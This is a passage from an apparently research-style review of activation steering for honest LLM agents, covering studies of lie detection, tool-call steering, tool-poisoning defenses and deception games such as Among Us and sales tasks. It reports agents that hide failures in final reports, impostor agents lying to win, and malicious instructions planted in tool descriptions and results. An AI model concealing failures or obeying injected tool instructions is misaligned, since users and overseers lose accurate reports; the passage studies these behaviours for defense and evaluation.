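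When used for steering, the directions that best detected lies either failed to reduce lying or destroyed the reports. One of them was a difference between average activations, the same general kind of vector that worked for Li and colleagues. The two studies differ in models, tasks and where they apply the vector, and it isn't clear which difference matters. A direction that detects lies well therefore needs a separate test for steering.

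### Honesty at four strengths in a game

*Four Bridges* (2026) measures how honesty varies with steering strength when several agents interact. One informed agent can warn the others about a "death room" or lead them into it. The researchers steered this agent, Qwen3.6-27B, with the StTP method at four coefficients and ran 49 games at each. The other players were unsteered copies of Gemma 4 31B.

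| Coefficient | Deceptive | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 6% |
| 12 | 35% | 39% |
| 24 | 4% | 67% |
| 36 | 0% | 92% |

Even at a coefficient of 0, StTP intervenes weakly, because it moves dishonest tokens to the average position of honest ones. Honesty reached half of its highest level at a coefficient between 12 and 24. Testing the same vector in chat across a range of coefficients, with the same scoring, would show whether the move into the game had shifted that point.

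The researchers found no evidence that steering impaired play, though with 49 games per setting they could easily have missed a small loss. They also counted mixed games, which made up 24% of games at a coefficient of 12 and 29% at a coefficient of 24. In many of these, the agent sent another player towards the death room and disclosed the danger only later. An agent steered this strongly could delete the old database and report it truthfully only afterwards.

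## Agents steered on other traits: failed tool calls and shorter task runs

The experiments on honest agents mostly scored what the agents disclosed, not how well they performed their tasks. Two other studies from 2026 recorded more of the agents' work, but neither steered honesty. One steered an agent on traits such as autonomy and counted its tool calls. The other steered agents towards behaviour that had succeeded on similar tasks and measured their performance.

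### Five traits in one agent

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, an open model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. The agent could run code, search the web, read a file, write a file or ask the user a question. Each of the 50 scenarios lasted at most five turns, and the tools returned stored responses. Yap ran every scenario once without steering and once under each of 35 steering conditions, for 1,800 runs in all.

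The traits were autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration (openness to new approaches and uncertainty) and deference (following instructions literally and not challenging the user). For each trait, Yap generated pairs of prompts, one meant to bring out the trait and one meant to suppress it, and passed the model's activations through a sparse autoencoder. Yap then trained a linear probe to distinguish the two kinds of prompt using the autoencoder's features. The steering vector is the sum of the features' directions in the residual stream, each multiplied by the probe's weight for that feature.

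Yap counted questions to the user, other tool calls and turns, and used the share of runs with no tool call as the sign of breakdown. Yap did not score whether the agent completed any task. Without steering, the agent made only 67 tool calls in 50 runs, and 78% of them were questions to the user. It made no tool calls in 38% of runs.

### From more calls to none

The table shows what happened when Yap steered every token. The last two columns for each vector are averages per run.

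| α | Autonomy: no call | Questions | Other calls | Tool use: no call | Questions | Other calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 1.04 | 0.30 | 38% | 1.04 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 22% | 1.46 | 0.88 | 52% | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.12 | 2.10 | 58% | 0.34 | 1.48 |
| 3 | 36% | 0.02 | 1.92 | 26% | 0.26 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 100% | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |

Autonomy steering had a usable range. At α = 2, the agent almost stopped asking questions and made seven times as many other tool calls. At α = 5, it made no calls in any scenario. The collapse begins somewhere between 3 and 5, but Yap tested no values in between.

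The share of runs with no tool call is only a rough sign of breakdown, and it is clearest near 100%. The unsteered agent made no call in 19 of the 50 runs, presumably because it answered some of those requests in plain text. With autonomy steering, the agent made no call in 15 runs at α = 2 and 18 at α = 3, differences that could easily be chance. A run can also contain a call and still be incoherent.

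Steering on tool use at α = 2 raised the average from 1.34 to 1.82 calls per run, even though 29 runs had no recorded call, ten more than without steering. The other 21 runs averaged 4.3 calls each, compared with 2.2 in the unsteered runs that had any. Yap mentions unstable formatting as α approached 3, so some of the runs without a recorded call may contain attempted calls that the software couldn't read.

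At α = 3 the agent made 213 calls, 88% of them web searches. Yap describes this as a new mode of behaviour, but a few runs may account for much of it. The average number of calls other than questions rose from 0.30 to 4.00, yet the effect size, Cohen's d (the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation), was only 0.39. That implies a standard deviation of about 13 calls among the steered runs. Since their average was only 4, at least one run must have made around 40 calls or more within its five turns.

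The other three vectors had less useful ranges. The agent collapsed at α = 3 when steered on deference at every token, but the deference vector is nearly three times as long as the autonomy vector, so the same α is a much larger intervention. With the persistence and risk vectors, the agent asked fewer questions but did little else instead, and higher coefficients made this worse.

### Why more calls can mean fewer right answers

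An agent may search four times because it needs four facts, or because it ignored the first result and is repeating the same search. Counting calls doesn't distinguish these cases. Extra calls help when the agent lacks information and uses the results.

In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, raising a small agent's search rate from almost zero to about 1.1 per question increased its accuracy from 29% to 56%. Stronger steering caused failed calls. At a coefficient of 3, the model began to write malformed calls in the setting where it already used tools most. Two other models, when steered strongly, called tools that did not exist.

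Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, found the opposite effect on accuracy. Their models write a heading such as "Reasoning" or "Search" before each step. The researchers built a vector that pushes the model away from tool headings. Adding it reduces tool calls, and removing the model's own activation along that direction increases them. These are two of their five models on questions that need up-to-date information:

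| Model | Steering | Calls per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 2.08 | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Towards fewer calls | 1.90 | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Towards more calls | 2.99 | 48% |
| Mistral-Nemo | None | 1.19 | 59% |
| Mistral-Nemo | Towards fewer calls | 1.20 | 47% |
| Mistral-Nemo | Towards more calls | 1.87 | 45% |

Steering towards more calls lowered accuracy on all five models, both here and on mathematics problems. In the second row for Mistral-Nemo, accuracy fell by 12 points although the number of calls barely changed, so anyone monitoring only the number of calls could miss the drop. Steering must have affected something else, such as what the model searched for or how it read the results.

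The same question remains open for Yap's autonomy results. Code execution rose from 0% to 48% of the agent's calls at α = 2, but Yap did not check whether the code was correct.

### Acting instead of asking

Yap also found that no vector changed only its own trait. The table gives Cohen's d at α = 2 with every token steered. A positive number means an increase over the unsteered agent.

| Vector | Runs with no question to the user | Other tool calls | Turns |
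|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 |
| Risk calibration | 1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 |

All five vectors made the agent less likely to ask the user anything. Yap concludes that they mainly move the agent along a single axis, from deferring to the user to acting independently. The deference vector moved it the same way as the autonomy vector, contrary to what its name suggests. (It was meant to raise literal obedience, which may leave an agent with fewer reasons to ask.)

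The evidence for that axis is strong for three of the vectors and weaker for persistence and risk. Yap's autonomy score counts any run without a question as autonomous, even if the agent does nothing, so the collapsed agent at α = 5 gets a perfect score. The persistence and risk vectors scored highest on this measure, but their increases in other tool calls were small and could be due to chance. Both vectors also shortened the runs, and stopping sooner is hard to describe as more independent action.

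The spill-over would have been hard to predict from the vectors, because their directions are almost unrelated (the cosine similarity between any two is at most 0.086). Yet they had similar effects on how often the agent consulted its user. An honesty vector could therefore affect this too, even if it is almost unrelated to an autonomy vector. As with the directions for detecting lies, a probe that predicted a trait well did not always yield a vector that steered it well. The risk and tool-use probes read the same layer and predicted their traits almost equally well (R² of 0.795 and 0.792), but only the tool-use vector redirected the agent towards other calls.

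Questions to the user matter for honesty because they can disclose a problem early. If the migration agent asks at step 10 what to do about 19,000 missing records, the user learns of the failure thirty steps before the final report. A vector could make the report more truthful but delay that disclosure by making the agent less likely to ask. No study has measured whether honesty vectors make agents more or less likely to ask questions.

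### Steering only while the model writes

Yap repeated the autonomy test, steering only during prefill or only during decoding. At α = 2, the effect on tool calls other than questions was 1.01 with every token steered, 0.61 with prefill steering and 0.02 with decoding steering. The share of runs with no call stayed at exactly 38% under decoding steering. Yap infers that processing the prompt determines whether the model asks a question or acts, and that the recurrent layers carry this decision forward.

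Unusually, three of every four layers in this model are Gated DeltaNet layers, which keep a single running state instead of a key-value cache. *RidgeFill* (2026) explains that such a layer shrinks its state a little at each token and then adds that token's contribution, so older tokens fade. Steering during prefill can alter the state before the model writes anything. But the role of these recurrent layers is still a hypothesis, because the remaining layers use ordinary attention and can also carry information forward, and Yap did not run the test on a model without recurrent layers.

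"No detectable effect" is also a safer description than Yap's "zero effect". With 50 runs per condition, the margin of error on d is roughly ±0.4, so decoding steering at α = 2 could have had a moderate effect. Yap tested decoding steering only for autonomy, and never with a coefficient above 2. Steering fewer tokens may need a larger coefficient. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) tested other vectors, and its maximum coefficient on a Gemma model was 3 for steering all tokens and 50 for steering only output tokens. On a Llama model, the maximums were 3 and 80.

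Other experiments show that steering during decoding can work. Chen and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B only when it was about to write the token that opens each heading, and its calls on mathematics problems fell from 1.93 to 0.35 per question. Their models use ordinary attention, but steering during decoding may also work in models with recurrent layers. Herbster and colleagues limited honesty steering to generated tokens, and Qwen3.6-27B still gained 8 to 16 points. Its developer, Qwen, says the earlier Qwen3.5-27B has the same three-to-one pattern of layers as Yap's model, and Qwen3.6-27B may have kept it.

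Limiting steering to prefill did not always make it gentler. At α = 3, 72% of autonomy runs made no tool call when Yap steered only prefill, compared with 36% when Yap steered every token. For the tool-use vector, the figures were 76% and 26%. The model may struggle to continue without steering from a context it processed with steering. Steering an agent while it reads tool results but not while it writes would create a similar mismatch.

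### Vectors drawn from past runs

In *Neural Procedural Memory*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested steering as a way to improve an agent's work, using three small models in four simulated environments. In ALFWorld (up to 50 turns), the agent does household tasks through text commands, such as heating food and putting it away. In WebShop (up to 15 turns), it buys a product that fits a description. In ScienceWorld (up to 30 turns), it performs school experiments, and in BabyAI (up to 20 turns), it moves objects around a grid. These limits are all much higher than Yap's five turns.

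The method, NPM, builds a new vector for each task. The researchers first had the model attempt each training task 16 times and stored its activations. They contrasted these in two ways:

- Between runs: the activation at the end of a successful run against the activation at the end of a failed run on the same task.
- Within a failed run: the average activation over useful steps against the average over steps that repeated an earlier command or caused an error.

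For a new task, the software finds the eight most similar training tasks, pools their contrasts and keeps the main axis of the differences as the steering vector. It uses contrasts within runs if successful runs on the similar tasks were more than 1.5 times as long as average, because long tasks tend to fail through loops and bad commands. Otherwise it uses contrasts between runs. It then adds the vector at three layers while the model generates text.

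The software chooses the steering strength from a list of candidate coefficients. It picks the largest one that keeps the next-token probabilities close to those of the unsteered model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

These are the results for Qwen3-8B. ALFWorld scores are success rates in percent, and the others are average rewards.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld | BabyAI |
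|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 39.6 | 46.3 | 25.0 | 11.7 |
| Fixed vector (CAA) | 47.0 | 20.7 | 9.2 | 14.3 |
| Fixed vector (Mass-Mean) | 49.3 | 44.3 | 25.3 | 8.7 |
| NPM | 56.7 | 48.2 | 26.1 | 14.3 |
| Written workflows | 62.7 | 48.9 | 29.6 | 10.4 |
| NPM and workflows | 66.4 | 53.9 | 31.9 | 15.3 |

NPM raised the success rate in ALFWorld by 17 points on this model, 10 on Qwen3-4B and 7 on MiniCPM3-4B. It improved 11 of 12 scores across the three models and four environments, though several gains were tiny. Workflows, written instructions taken from past runs and placed in the prompt, did better than NPM on average for all three models. Combining workflows with NPM gave the highest averages.

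The rows for fixed vectors are more relevant to honesty steering, because an honesty vector is normally the same for every task. CAA lowered 8 of the 12 scores, even though the researchers had built its vector to help with these tasks. On Qwen3-8B it cut the WebShop reward by more than half, and on Qwen3-4B the BabyAI reward fell from 18.8 to 3.5. Mass-Mean also applied one fixed vector, but its average stayed within about two points of the unsteered agent on each model, so a fixed vector does not have to be this harmful. CAA may have been too strong, since Zhao and colleagues describe the limit on strength for NPM but don't say whether it also applied to CAA.

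The only evidence that steering shortened the work is a single example. In an ALFWorld task that involved heating an object, the unsteered agent took 33 steps and the agent steered with the between-run vector took 14. Zhao and colleagues do not report average step counts. Interpreting an average would also require the success rate, because an agent can finish sooner by giving up or by wrongly announcing that it is done.

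Declaring the task complete too early was a common failure. The researchers split Qwen3-4B's activations in ALFWorld into 16 features and had another language model label them. One feature, labelled as declaring the task complete too early, was active in 40% of steps in failed runs and 8% in successful ones. Steering with the within-run vector suppressed this feature in the heating task. The agent may believe the task is complete when it says so, so correcting this error could make it more accurate without making it more honest.

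In another example, an agent had to put two CDs in a safe but could carry only one at a time. An agent with written instructions tried to pick up the second CD and carried on as if it held both, even though the command had been rejected. It then repeated an impossible command until the software detected a loop. The steered agent got the same rejection, but it delivered the first CD and went back for the second.

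### What carries over to honesty vectors

| | Yap | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of vector | Prompt pairs written for a trait | The model's past runs on similar tasks |
| Strength | Set in advance, from 1 to 10 | Limited by its effect on the next token |
| Tokens steered | All, prefill only or decoding only | Generated tokens |
| Longest episode | 5 turns | 15 to 50 turns |
| Measure of success | Numbers and types of tool call | Task success or reward |

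The two studies seem to point in opposite directions, with one agent collapsing and the other improving, but they differ in too many ways for their results to conflict. For instance, the agents with longer episodes also had vectors chosen for each task and a limit on steering strength, so their results don't show that longer episodes are safer. Neither study tested a matched random vector, so some of the silence in Yap's runs and some of the lost reward under CAA could come from steering at that strength in any direction.

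A vector built for one trait can also change how often an agent calls tools, which tools it picks and whether it consults the user, so an experiment on honesty vectors should record all of these along with task success. The size and direction of the changes can't be predicted for honesty vectors, since they varied even among Yap's five vectors on one model.

The limit on strength suits NPM because most useful corrections to an agent's routine are small. It may work less well for honesty steering, which may need to make a large change at a few tokens, such as where the migration agent would have written that all records had moved. Keeping the next word close to what the unsteered model would have written could protect file paths and commands throughout the episode but weaken the steering at the sentence it was meant to change.

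## Reasoning and the use of tool results under steering

An agent can make the right tool call and still misuse the result. The migration agent might query the old database, receive the correct record count, then subtract it from the wrong total. Counting tool calls would not detect this mistake, and a task score would show only that something had gone wrong. Several experiments examine more closely how steering affects an agent's reasoning and use of tool results, but none tested honesty steering.

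### Making an agent suspicious of its tools

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* tests what agents do when a tool returns a plausible but wrong result. In one test, the agent runs code to evaluate an expression, such as the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5. Before the agent reads the output, the software multiplies or divides each number by a factor between 1.01 and 2 and also reverses its sign in half of the problems.

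The agents often copied the altered number into their answers, although their activations differed from those after a sound result. A classifier could tell the two cases apart almost perfectly, even when it saw only runs in which the agent had accepted the result. To make a steering vector from this difference, the researchers subtracted the activations after a sound result from those after an altered one on 200 problems and averaged the differences. Adding the vector should make an agent less likely to accept what it reads.

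At α = 1, the push at each steered layer equals the average distance between the two cases along the vector. The researchers steered three neighbouring layers at every token from the first tool result onward, and tested the agents on another 100 problems. The table shows how many of the 100 runs had each outcome. "Other wrong" counts runs whose answers were not copied, correct or missing.

| Model | α | Correct, sound results | Copied, altered results | Correct, altered results | Other wrong, altered results | No answer, altered results |
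|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0 | 100 | 58 | 23 | 19 | 0 |
| | 0.25 | 100 | 45 | 29 | 26 | 0 |
| | 0.5 | 99 | 40 | 18 | 42 | 0 |
| | 1 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 57 | 38 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 | 100 | 28 | 17 | 55 | 0 |
| | 0.25 | 99 | 25 | 7 | 68 | 0 |
| | 0.5 | 95 | 29 | 7 | 64 | 0 |
| | 1 | 24 | 23 | 10 | 57 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0 | 100 | 46 | 28 | 3 | 23 |
| | 0.25 | 99 | 42 | 29 | 2 | 27 |
| | 0.5 | 96 | 39 | 28 | 2 | 31 |
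| | 1 | 87 | 31 | 27 | 1 | 41 |

Mild steering barely reduced accuracy when the tool results were sound. At α = 0.25, no model lost more than one problem in 100, and at α = 0.5 the largest loss was five. At α = 1, Qwen and Gemma got most of the problems wrong even though the tool had given them the right answer. A small loss of skill could go unnoticed at the lower strengths, because an agent with a sound result only has to round and copy it.

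The benefit of the added suspicion was also small. At α = 0.25, Qwen copied 13 fewer altered numbers and gave six more correct answers, but with 100 problems that gain could be due to chance. At α = 0.5, it copied even fewer altered numbers but gave fewer correct answers than without steering. It mostly replaced the tool's wrong numbers with other wrong numbers.

GPT-OSS more often failed to answer. In 23 of its runs it received no tool result, so the software altered nothing and applied no steering. Those runs should have come out the same in every condition, and all 23 must have been correct, since the unsteered model scored 100 with sound results. That leaves 77 runs with an altered result, of which 5 were correct at α = 0 and 4 at α = 1. From α = 0 to α = 1, copied answers fell by 15 and runs without an answer rose by 18. The agent may have kept checking until it reached its limit of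 300 tokens per turn.

Suspicion alone did not lead the models to solve the problems themselves, although they could have solved many of them without the tool. On the full set of 300 problems, with no tool, Qwen was right 66% of the time, Gemma 83% and GPT-OSS 85%.

The losses at α = 1 probably involve more than suspicion. If steering had only made unaltered results look altered, Qwen should still have copied them about 58% of the time, as it did with altered results, and those answers would have been correct, but it scored only 10%. One possible reason is that the researchers added the vector at three consecutive layers, which could have made the total push about three times the natural difference.

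When the researchers reversed the vector (α = −0.5), which should have made Gemma more trusting, the model copied the altered number about as often as before (29 times, compared with 28), but its correct answers rose from 17 to 36. Like Yap's deference vector, this one did not have the effect its construction suggests. The researchers did not test reversed steering with sound results, so it is unknown whether it harms performance in that case.

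A plain instruction worked about as well as mild steering, or better. Told to verify conflicting results with a different check, Qwen copied 43% of altered numbers instead of 52%, and GPT-OSS copied 40% instead of 55%. Gemma did not improve. All three were right at least 99% of the time with sound results. (These figures cover all 300 problems, so they differ slightly from those in the table.)

Some of the copying looks like an honesty problem. When a version of Qwen3-30B that reasons before answering copied an altered number, its reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% of the time and the correct value 73% of the time. Yet across all 14 models in the study, agents that copied false content from search or code results warned the user in only 4.2% of their answers. An honesty vector might make an agent disclose such doubts, but it might also make the agent repeat the tool's number more faithfully,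 since that number is in its context. Nobody appears to have tested which happens.

### Accuracy when steering changes the number of calls

For a vector that controls tool calls, the number of calls can change much more than the number of correct answers. Chen and colleagues, whose vector acts at the headings before each step, found this on mathematics problems when they steered five models towards fewer calls at α = 1:

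| Model | Calls per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.90 → 0.56 | 13.3% → 11.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.93 → 0.35 | 51.0% → 48.3% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 2.35 → 0.52 | 46.0% → 43.5% |
| Mistral-Small | 1.55 → 0.13 | 76.0% → 65.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.53 → 0.82 | 67.5% → 63.2% |

Steering removed 77% to 92% of the tool calls, while four of the models lost less than five points of accuracy. Many of their calls were therefore unnecessary, or the models had not used the results well. Mistral-Small lost nearly 11 points. It was the most accurate model without steering, so it may have been making better use of the results.

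Asking the user a question also counts as a tool call in this study. In one set of tasks, the request leaves out details that the agent has to get from the user. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B asked 3.8 questions per task and scored 54.8 on one measure of recovering those details. When steered towards more questions, it asked 4.2 but scored only 15.5. When steered towards fewer, it asked 1.3 and scored 16.3. The steered agent recovered about equally little whether it asked one question or four, so either its questions became less useful or it made worse use of the replies. The software edited only the tokens that open a heading, not the wording of any question.

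Someone who only counted the migration agent's questions could therefore conclude that steering had made it more open with its user, even if it had stopped asking about the missing records.

The output format of the runs used to build the vector also affected whether steering did damage. In a small test on Llama-3.1-8B, Chen and colleagues took a vector from runs with ordinary text headings and applied it to an agent that writes its actions as JSON. It removed 64% of the tool calls and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 32.5% compared with 33.0%. A vector taken from JSON runs also reduced the agent's calls, but accuracy collapsed because the model wrote malformed output. Building a vector from the agent's own format therefore doesn't guarantee that the steered agent will still write that format correctly.

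Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, studied the decision to call a tool in isolation. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differ only in the verb. "Write the function" leads the model to call a tool, and "discuss the function" leads it to answer in text. On Qwen3-8B, they averaged the difference in layer-24 activations between the paired requests at the last token before the reply. Adding this vector once at that position makes a tool call more likely, and subtracting it makes one less likely.

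They then applied the vectors inside conversations from τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. For Qwen3-8B, the contexts were between about 5,400 and 15,700 tokens long and offered 16 to 43 tools. Subtracting the vector stopped 36.7% of the model's tool calls, and adding it turned 70.0% of text replies into calls. Across seven models, each with its own vector, subtraction stopped 37 to 97% of calls, and addition turned 8 to 92% of text replies into calls. A matched random vector started no calls on any model and stopped at most 17% of calls.

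These figures measure only how often the first token of the next reply opened a tool call. The researchers did not evaluate whether the agent chose a suitable tool, gave it valid arguments or finished the customer's task. The vector may make a model start a call without anything useful to put in it.

The random vectors did more harm at a slightly higher strength. On separate requests that implied a need for a tool, subtracting a random vector 1.5 times as long as the tool-call vector stopped 5% of calls on Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, 16% on Qwen3-8B and 74% on Qwen3.5-9B. Strong steering in an arbitrary direction can therefore stop a model from using its tools.

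Gong and colleagues also traced tool calling to the agent's prompt. With the full prompt and a neutral request, Qwen3-8B assigned a tool call a probability of 0.85. The probability was close to 0 without the template that shows how to write a call, and close to 1 with only the template. In Pinto's tests, the agent format alone accounted for the change in how strongly refusal steering worked. A vector that changes how a model processes these formatting instructions could therefore affect its tool use, even if the vector is unrelated to tools.

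### Models that reason before they answer

Many current agents use reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they act. A steering vector that works on an ordinary model may have little effect on a reasoning model. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the same architecture but was trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning. They steered cognitive bias, using questions designed to elicit a typical mistake, such as ignoring how common something is.

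Their full benchmark has 470 questions in 11 categories, and they steered the models on the three categories where the models were most vulnerable. On Llama, the share of answers that fell for the trap dropped steadily from 69% at α = −5 to 31% at α = +5, and no outputs were incoherent. On R1-Distill, they tried four layers, including the one where a classifier detected the bias best. At layer 31, the share moved by at most 5 points across all strengths, with no consistent direction. The percentages fit a test of about 80 questions, so 5 points would be four answers and could easily be noise.

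The result on Llama is unlikely to come from disturbance alone. *CogBias* (2026) found that almost any sufficiently large push lowers bias scores, and that random directions did not differ significantly from learned ones. But Liu and Sreedhar's vector raised the scores when reversed, which a disturbance that only lowers them could not explain.

It is less clear why the vector failed on R1-Distill. The model still fell for many of the questions, and a classifier could still detect the bias in its activations, so there was a bias to change. The coefficients may have been too small for this model, and Liu and Sreedhar do not rule out that a calibrated or changing intervention would work. The written reasoning may also counteract the steering. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering reversed 39% of the same model's refusals when the chain of thought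 was kept fixed, and 70% when it was removed.

If a model makes its decision in its reasoning text, steering that text should matter more than steering the final answer. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) supports this for emotion vectors. In several tests of risky choices, steering only the reasoning had broadly the same effect as steering everything the model wrote. *The Agent Knew* likewise found that steering the reasoning before a report was enough to reduce lies. In an agent, the same reasoning determines both what it reports and which command it runs next, so steering that makes the reports more honest can also disrupt the task.

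Steering can also interrupt reasoning that has become stuck. *Activation Steering for Tool-Poisoning Defense in Language-Model Agents* tests defences on Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode. The attacks come from *MCPTox* (2025), a benchmark in which the description of a tool contains malicious instructions that compete with the user's request. The researchers compared three kinds of steering:

- a vector made from the difference between average activations
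- a version of that vector filtered through a sparse autoencoder
- a network that generates a different intervention for each input

Both fixed vectors could substantially change the model's resistance to attack. The plain difference vector often made the malicious instruction less prominent in the model's reasoning, while the filtered vector often broke self-reinforcing loops in that reasoning. The generated interventions could defend better than either vector, but they were easy to apply too strongly.

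Steering may have improved coherence in these cases by breaking loops, but in the earlier conversation experiments, uniform steering made text more repetitive. The effect of steering on loops therefore depends on the vector and on the state of the text before steering. The researchers rely here on qualitative readings of the reasoning rather than a rate of incoherent outputs. They recommend testing ability on harmless tasks alongside any defence rate, because a model that had become worse at following all instructions could otherwise look well defended.

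*CounterSteer* (2026) takes a narrower approach to a similar attack, in which the malicious instructions arrive in a tool's result. It steers only the tokens of tool results, and only during prefill:

h′ = ‖h‖ × (h − ασd̂) / ‖h − ασd̂‖

Here d̂ is a direction of length 1 associated with the attack, σ is a scale for the layer, and the double bars denote length. The formula subtracts the direction and then restores the vector to its original length. The strength ranged from 5σ on Llama-3.1-8B to 12σ on Qwen3-30B. Steering isn't applied directly to the agent's own words, but the altered cache still affects them. Restricting honesty steering in the same way would interfere somewhat less with the agent's commands, but it would alter the model's representations of logs and error messages that the agent has to read accurately.

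### Mathematics and coding under honesty vectors

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report mathematics or coding accuracy for models steered with an honesty or truthfulness vector, which is a serious gap for agents that edit code or count records. The closest measurements are the drops in MMLU and MT-Bench scores that Herbster and colleagues found, but those scores combine mathematics with many other subjects.

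Adding a vector does not have to harm mathematical reasoning. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained a vector for each layer of four models while leaving the models' weights unchanged. On the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, the vectors matched the accuracy of full fine-tuning and sometimes exceeded it. But they trained these vectors for mathematics. An honesty vector comes from examples that were not selected for correct mathematics, so any effect on mathematical accuracy would be accidental.

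Steering can also harm one ability more than another. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes vectors that help a model judge whether an argument is valid, regardless of whether its conclusion is believable. The text stayed largely fluent at coefficients of about 0.4 to 0.6 and clearly degraded only from 0.8. Stronger steering sharply reduced performance on factual questions, while formal logic was often affected less. An honesty vector could instead harm formal logic more, so testing only one of these abilities would not be enough.

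Steering a model towards the truth can fail even when its activations contain the right information. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino studied Qwen3.6-27B, one of the two models that Herbster and colleagues steered towards honesty. A single sparse autoencoder feature distinguished what the model knew from what it did not, ranking them correctly about 81% of the time. But steering with several features induced hallucinations instead of making the model better calibrated about its own knowledge.

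A vector can also appear to change reasoning when it only favours a particular answer. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) tested vectors meant to repair errors in judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. On 500 items where the second sentence always followed from the first, Llama-3.2-1B was right 99.6% of the time without steering and 40.4% with it, because the steered model wrongly called 298 of them contradictions. No intermediate coefficient fixed the original errors without causing new ones.

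A Qwen model seemed to benefit from the same method. Its false contradictions fell from 270 to 129, which raised its accuracy from 46% to 74%. The researchers attribute both results to a bias towards one label, since the Qwen vector pushed the model towards the answer that happened to be correct on every item. An honesty vector could similarly push a model towards admitting fault, which would fit the false confessions in AuditBench. A mathematics or coding test for such a vector should therefore include both correct and incorrect work by the agent, and ask it to say which is which.

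## When a lower task score reflects honesty and when it reflects lost skill

An agent that can score higher by lying should score lower once it stops, even if it is as capable as before. Suppose a grader passes the migration agent whenever its final report claims that every record arrived. An unsteered agent that hides the 19,000 missing records passes, and a steered agent that mentions them fails, although both left the database in the same state. That drop in score comes from the honesty the user wanted, so it shouldn't count against steering. But if the steered agent had also botched a repair that the unsteered agent would have made, the failing grade wouldn't show that it had lost skill too.

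A lower task score is hardest to interpret in games of deception and in sales, where lying helps an agent succeed. Researchers have steered agents towards honesty in these same settings and recorded how well they performed.

### Impostors that lose

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, adapted the party game of that name into a text game for language models. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which uses its own text version, describes the rules. Most players are crewmates, who do simple tasks around a map, and a few are impostors, who try to eliminate the crewmates without being caught. Players act in private, then meet to share suspicions and vote on whom to eject. The crewmates need to finish their tasks or identify the impostors. In a post introducing *Among Us*, its creators explain that their prompts state only the rules and each player's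 objective, so an impostor lies because lying helps it win.

Herbster and colleagues put their honesty vector into the two impostors and left the crewmates unsteered. These are the results on Llama-3.3-70B:

| Steering of the impostors | Impostors win | Crewmates win |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 49% |
| StMP | 20% | 80% |
| StTP | 5% | 95% |

The researchers attribute the whole change to honesty. They argue that both gated methods restore honesty without measurable loss of ability, and they left uniform steering (SwFC) out of the game because it does reduce ability. But in their own benchmarks StTP, one of the gated methods, lowered Llama's MMLU score by about 16 points, compared with about 13 for SwFC, so the same standard should have ruled out StTP too.

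StMP meets the standard much better. It caused a loss of only about 3 points, yet the impostors' win rate still fell by 31 points, so honesty probably explains a large part of the result. The further 15-point drop in win rate under StTP is harder to explain. StTP made Llama more honest than StMP did in the disclosure tests, but it also did more damage, and either difference could have lost the impostors more games.

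The evidence from Qwen3.6-27B is easier to interpret, because StTP barely changed that model's MMLU score, while steering the impostors again raised the crewmates' win rate well above the unsteered level. But MMLU is an exam and doesn't test whether an impostor can plan a route, pick a moment without witnesses or write a move that the game accepts. The vector might also make an impostor reluctant to eliminate anyone, which would lose games even if its honesty and skill were unchanged.

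Game records could help show whether a lower win rate reflects honesty or lost skill. If steered impostors eliminated crewmates as often as before but were voted out after telling the truth in meetings, honesty would be the likely cause. Fewer eliminations or more rejected moves would suggest lost skill or reluctance. Herbster and colleagues report only the win rates and don't say how many games they ran.

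Steering the crewmates instead would be another useful test. They have little to gain from lying, so a drop in their win rate would probably mean that steering had made them worse players. Skill is harder to measure in impostors, because an honest impostor may lose almost every game however well it plays. At a win rate of 5%, a loss of skill could hardly lower the score further.

Herbster and colleagues say that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found steering ineffective in the same game. The earlier work did detect deception well. According to the post introducing the game, simple classifiers trained on factual questions that the model answered while pretending to be honest or dishonest also worked on the players' activations. Detecting lies therefore seems to have been easier than preventing them, as in *The Agent Knew*. Herbster and colleagues attribute the weak results in Anthropic's study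 to the quality of the vector and the choice of layer, which may also explain the difference here.

### Comparing sellers that are equally honest

In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) steered an agent that has to sell a product with known strengths and limitations. The agent talks to a fixed buyer agent for three rounds and is then scored separately on honesty and sales. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their honesty vector comes from 200 pairs of prompts that ask for a lie or for the truth, and they add it at layers 10 to 15.

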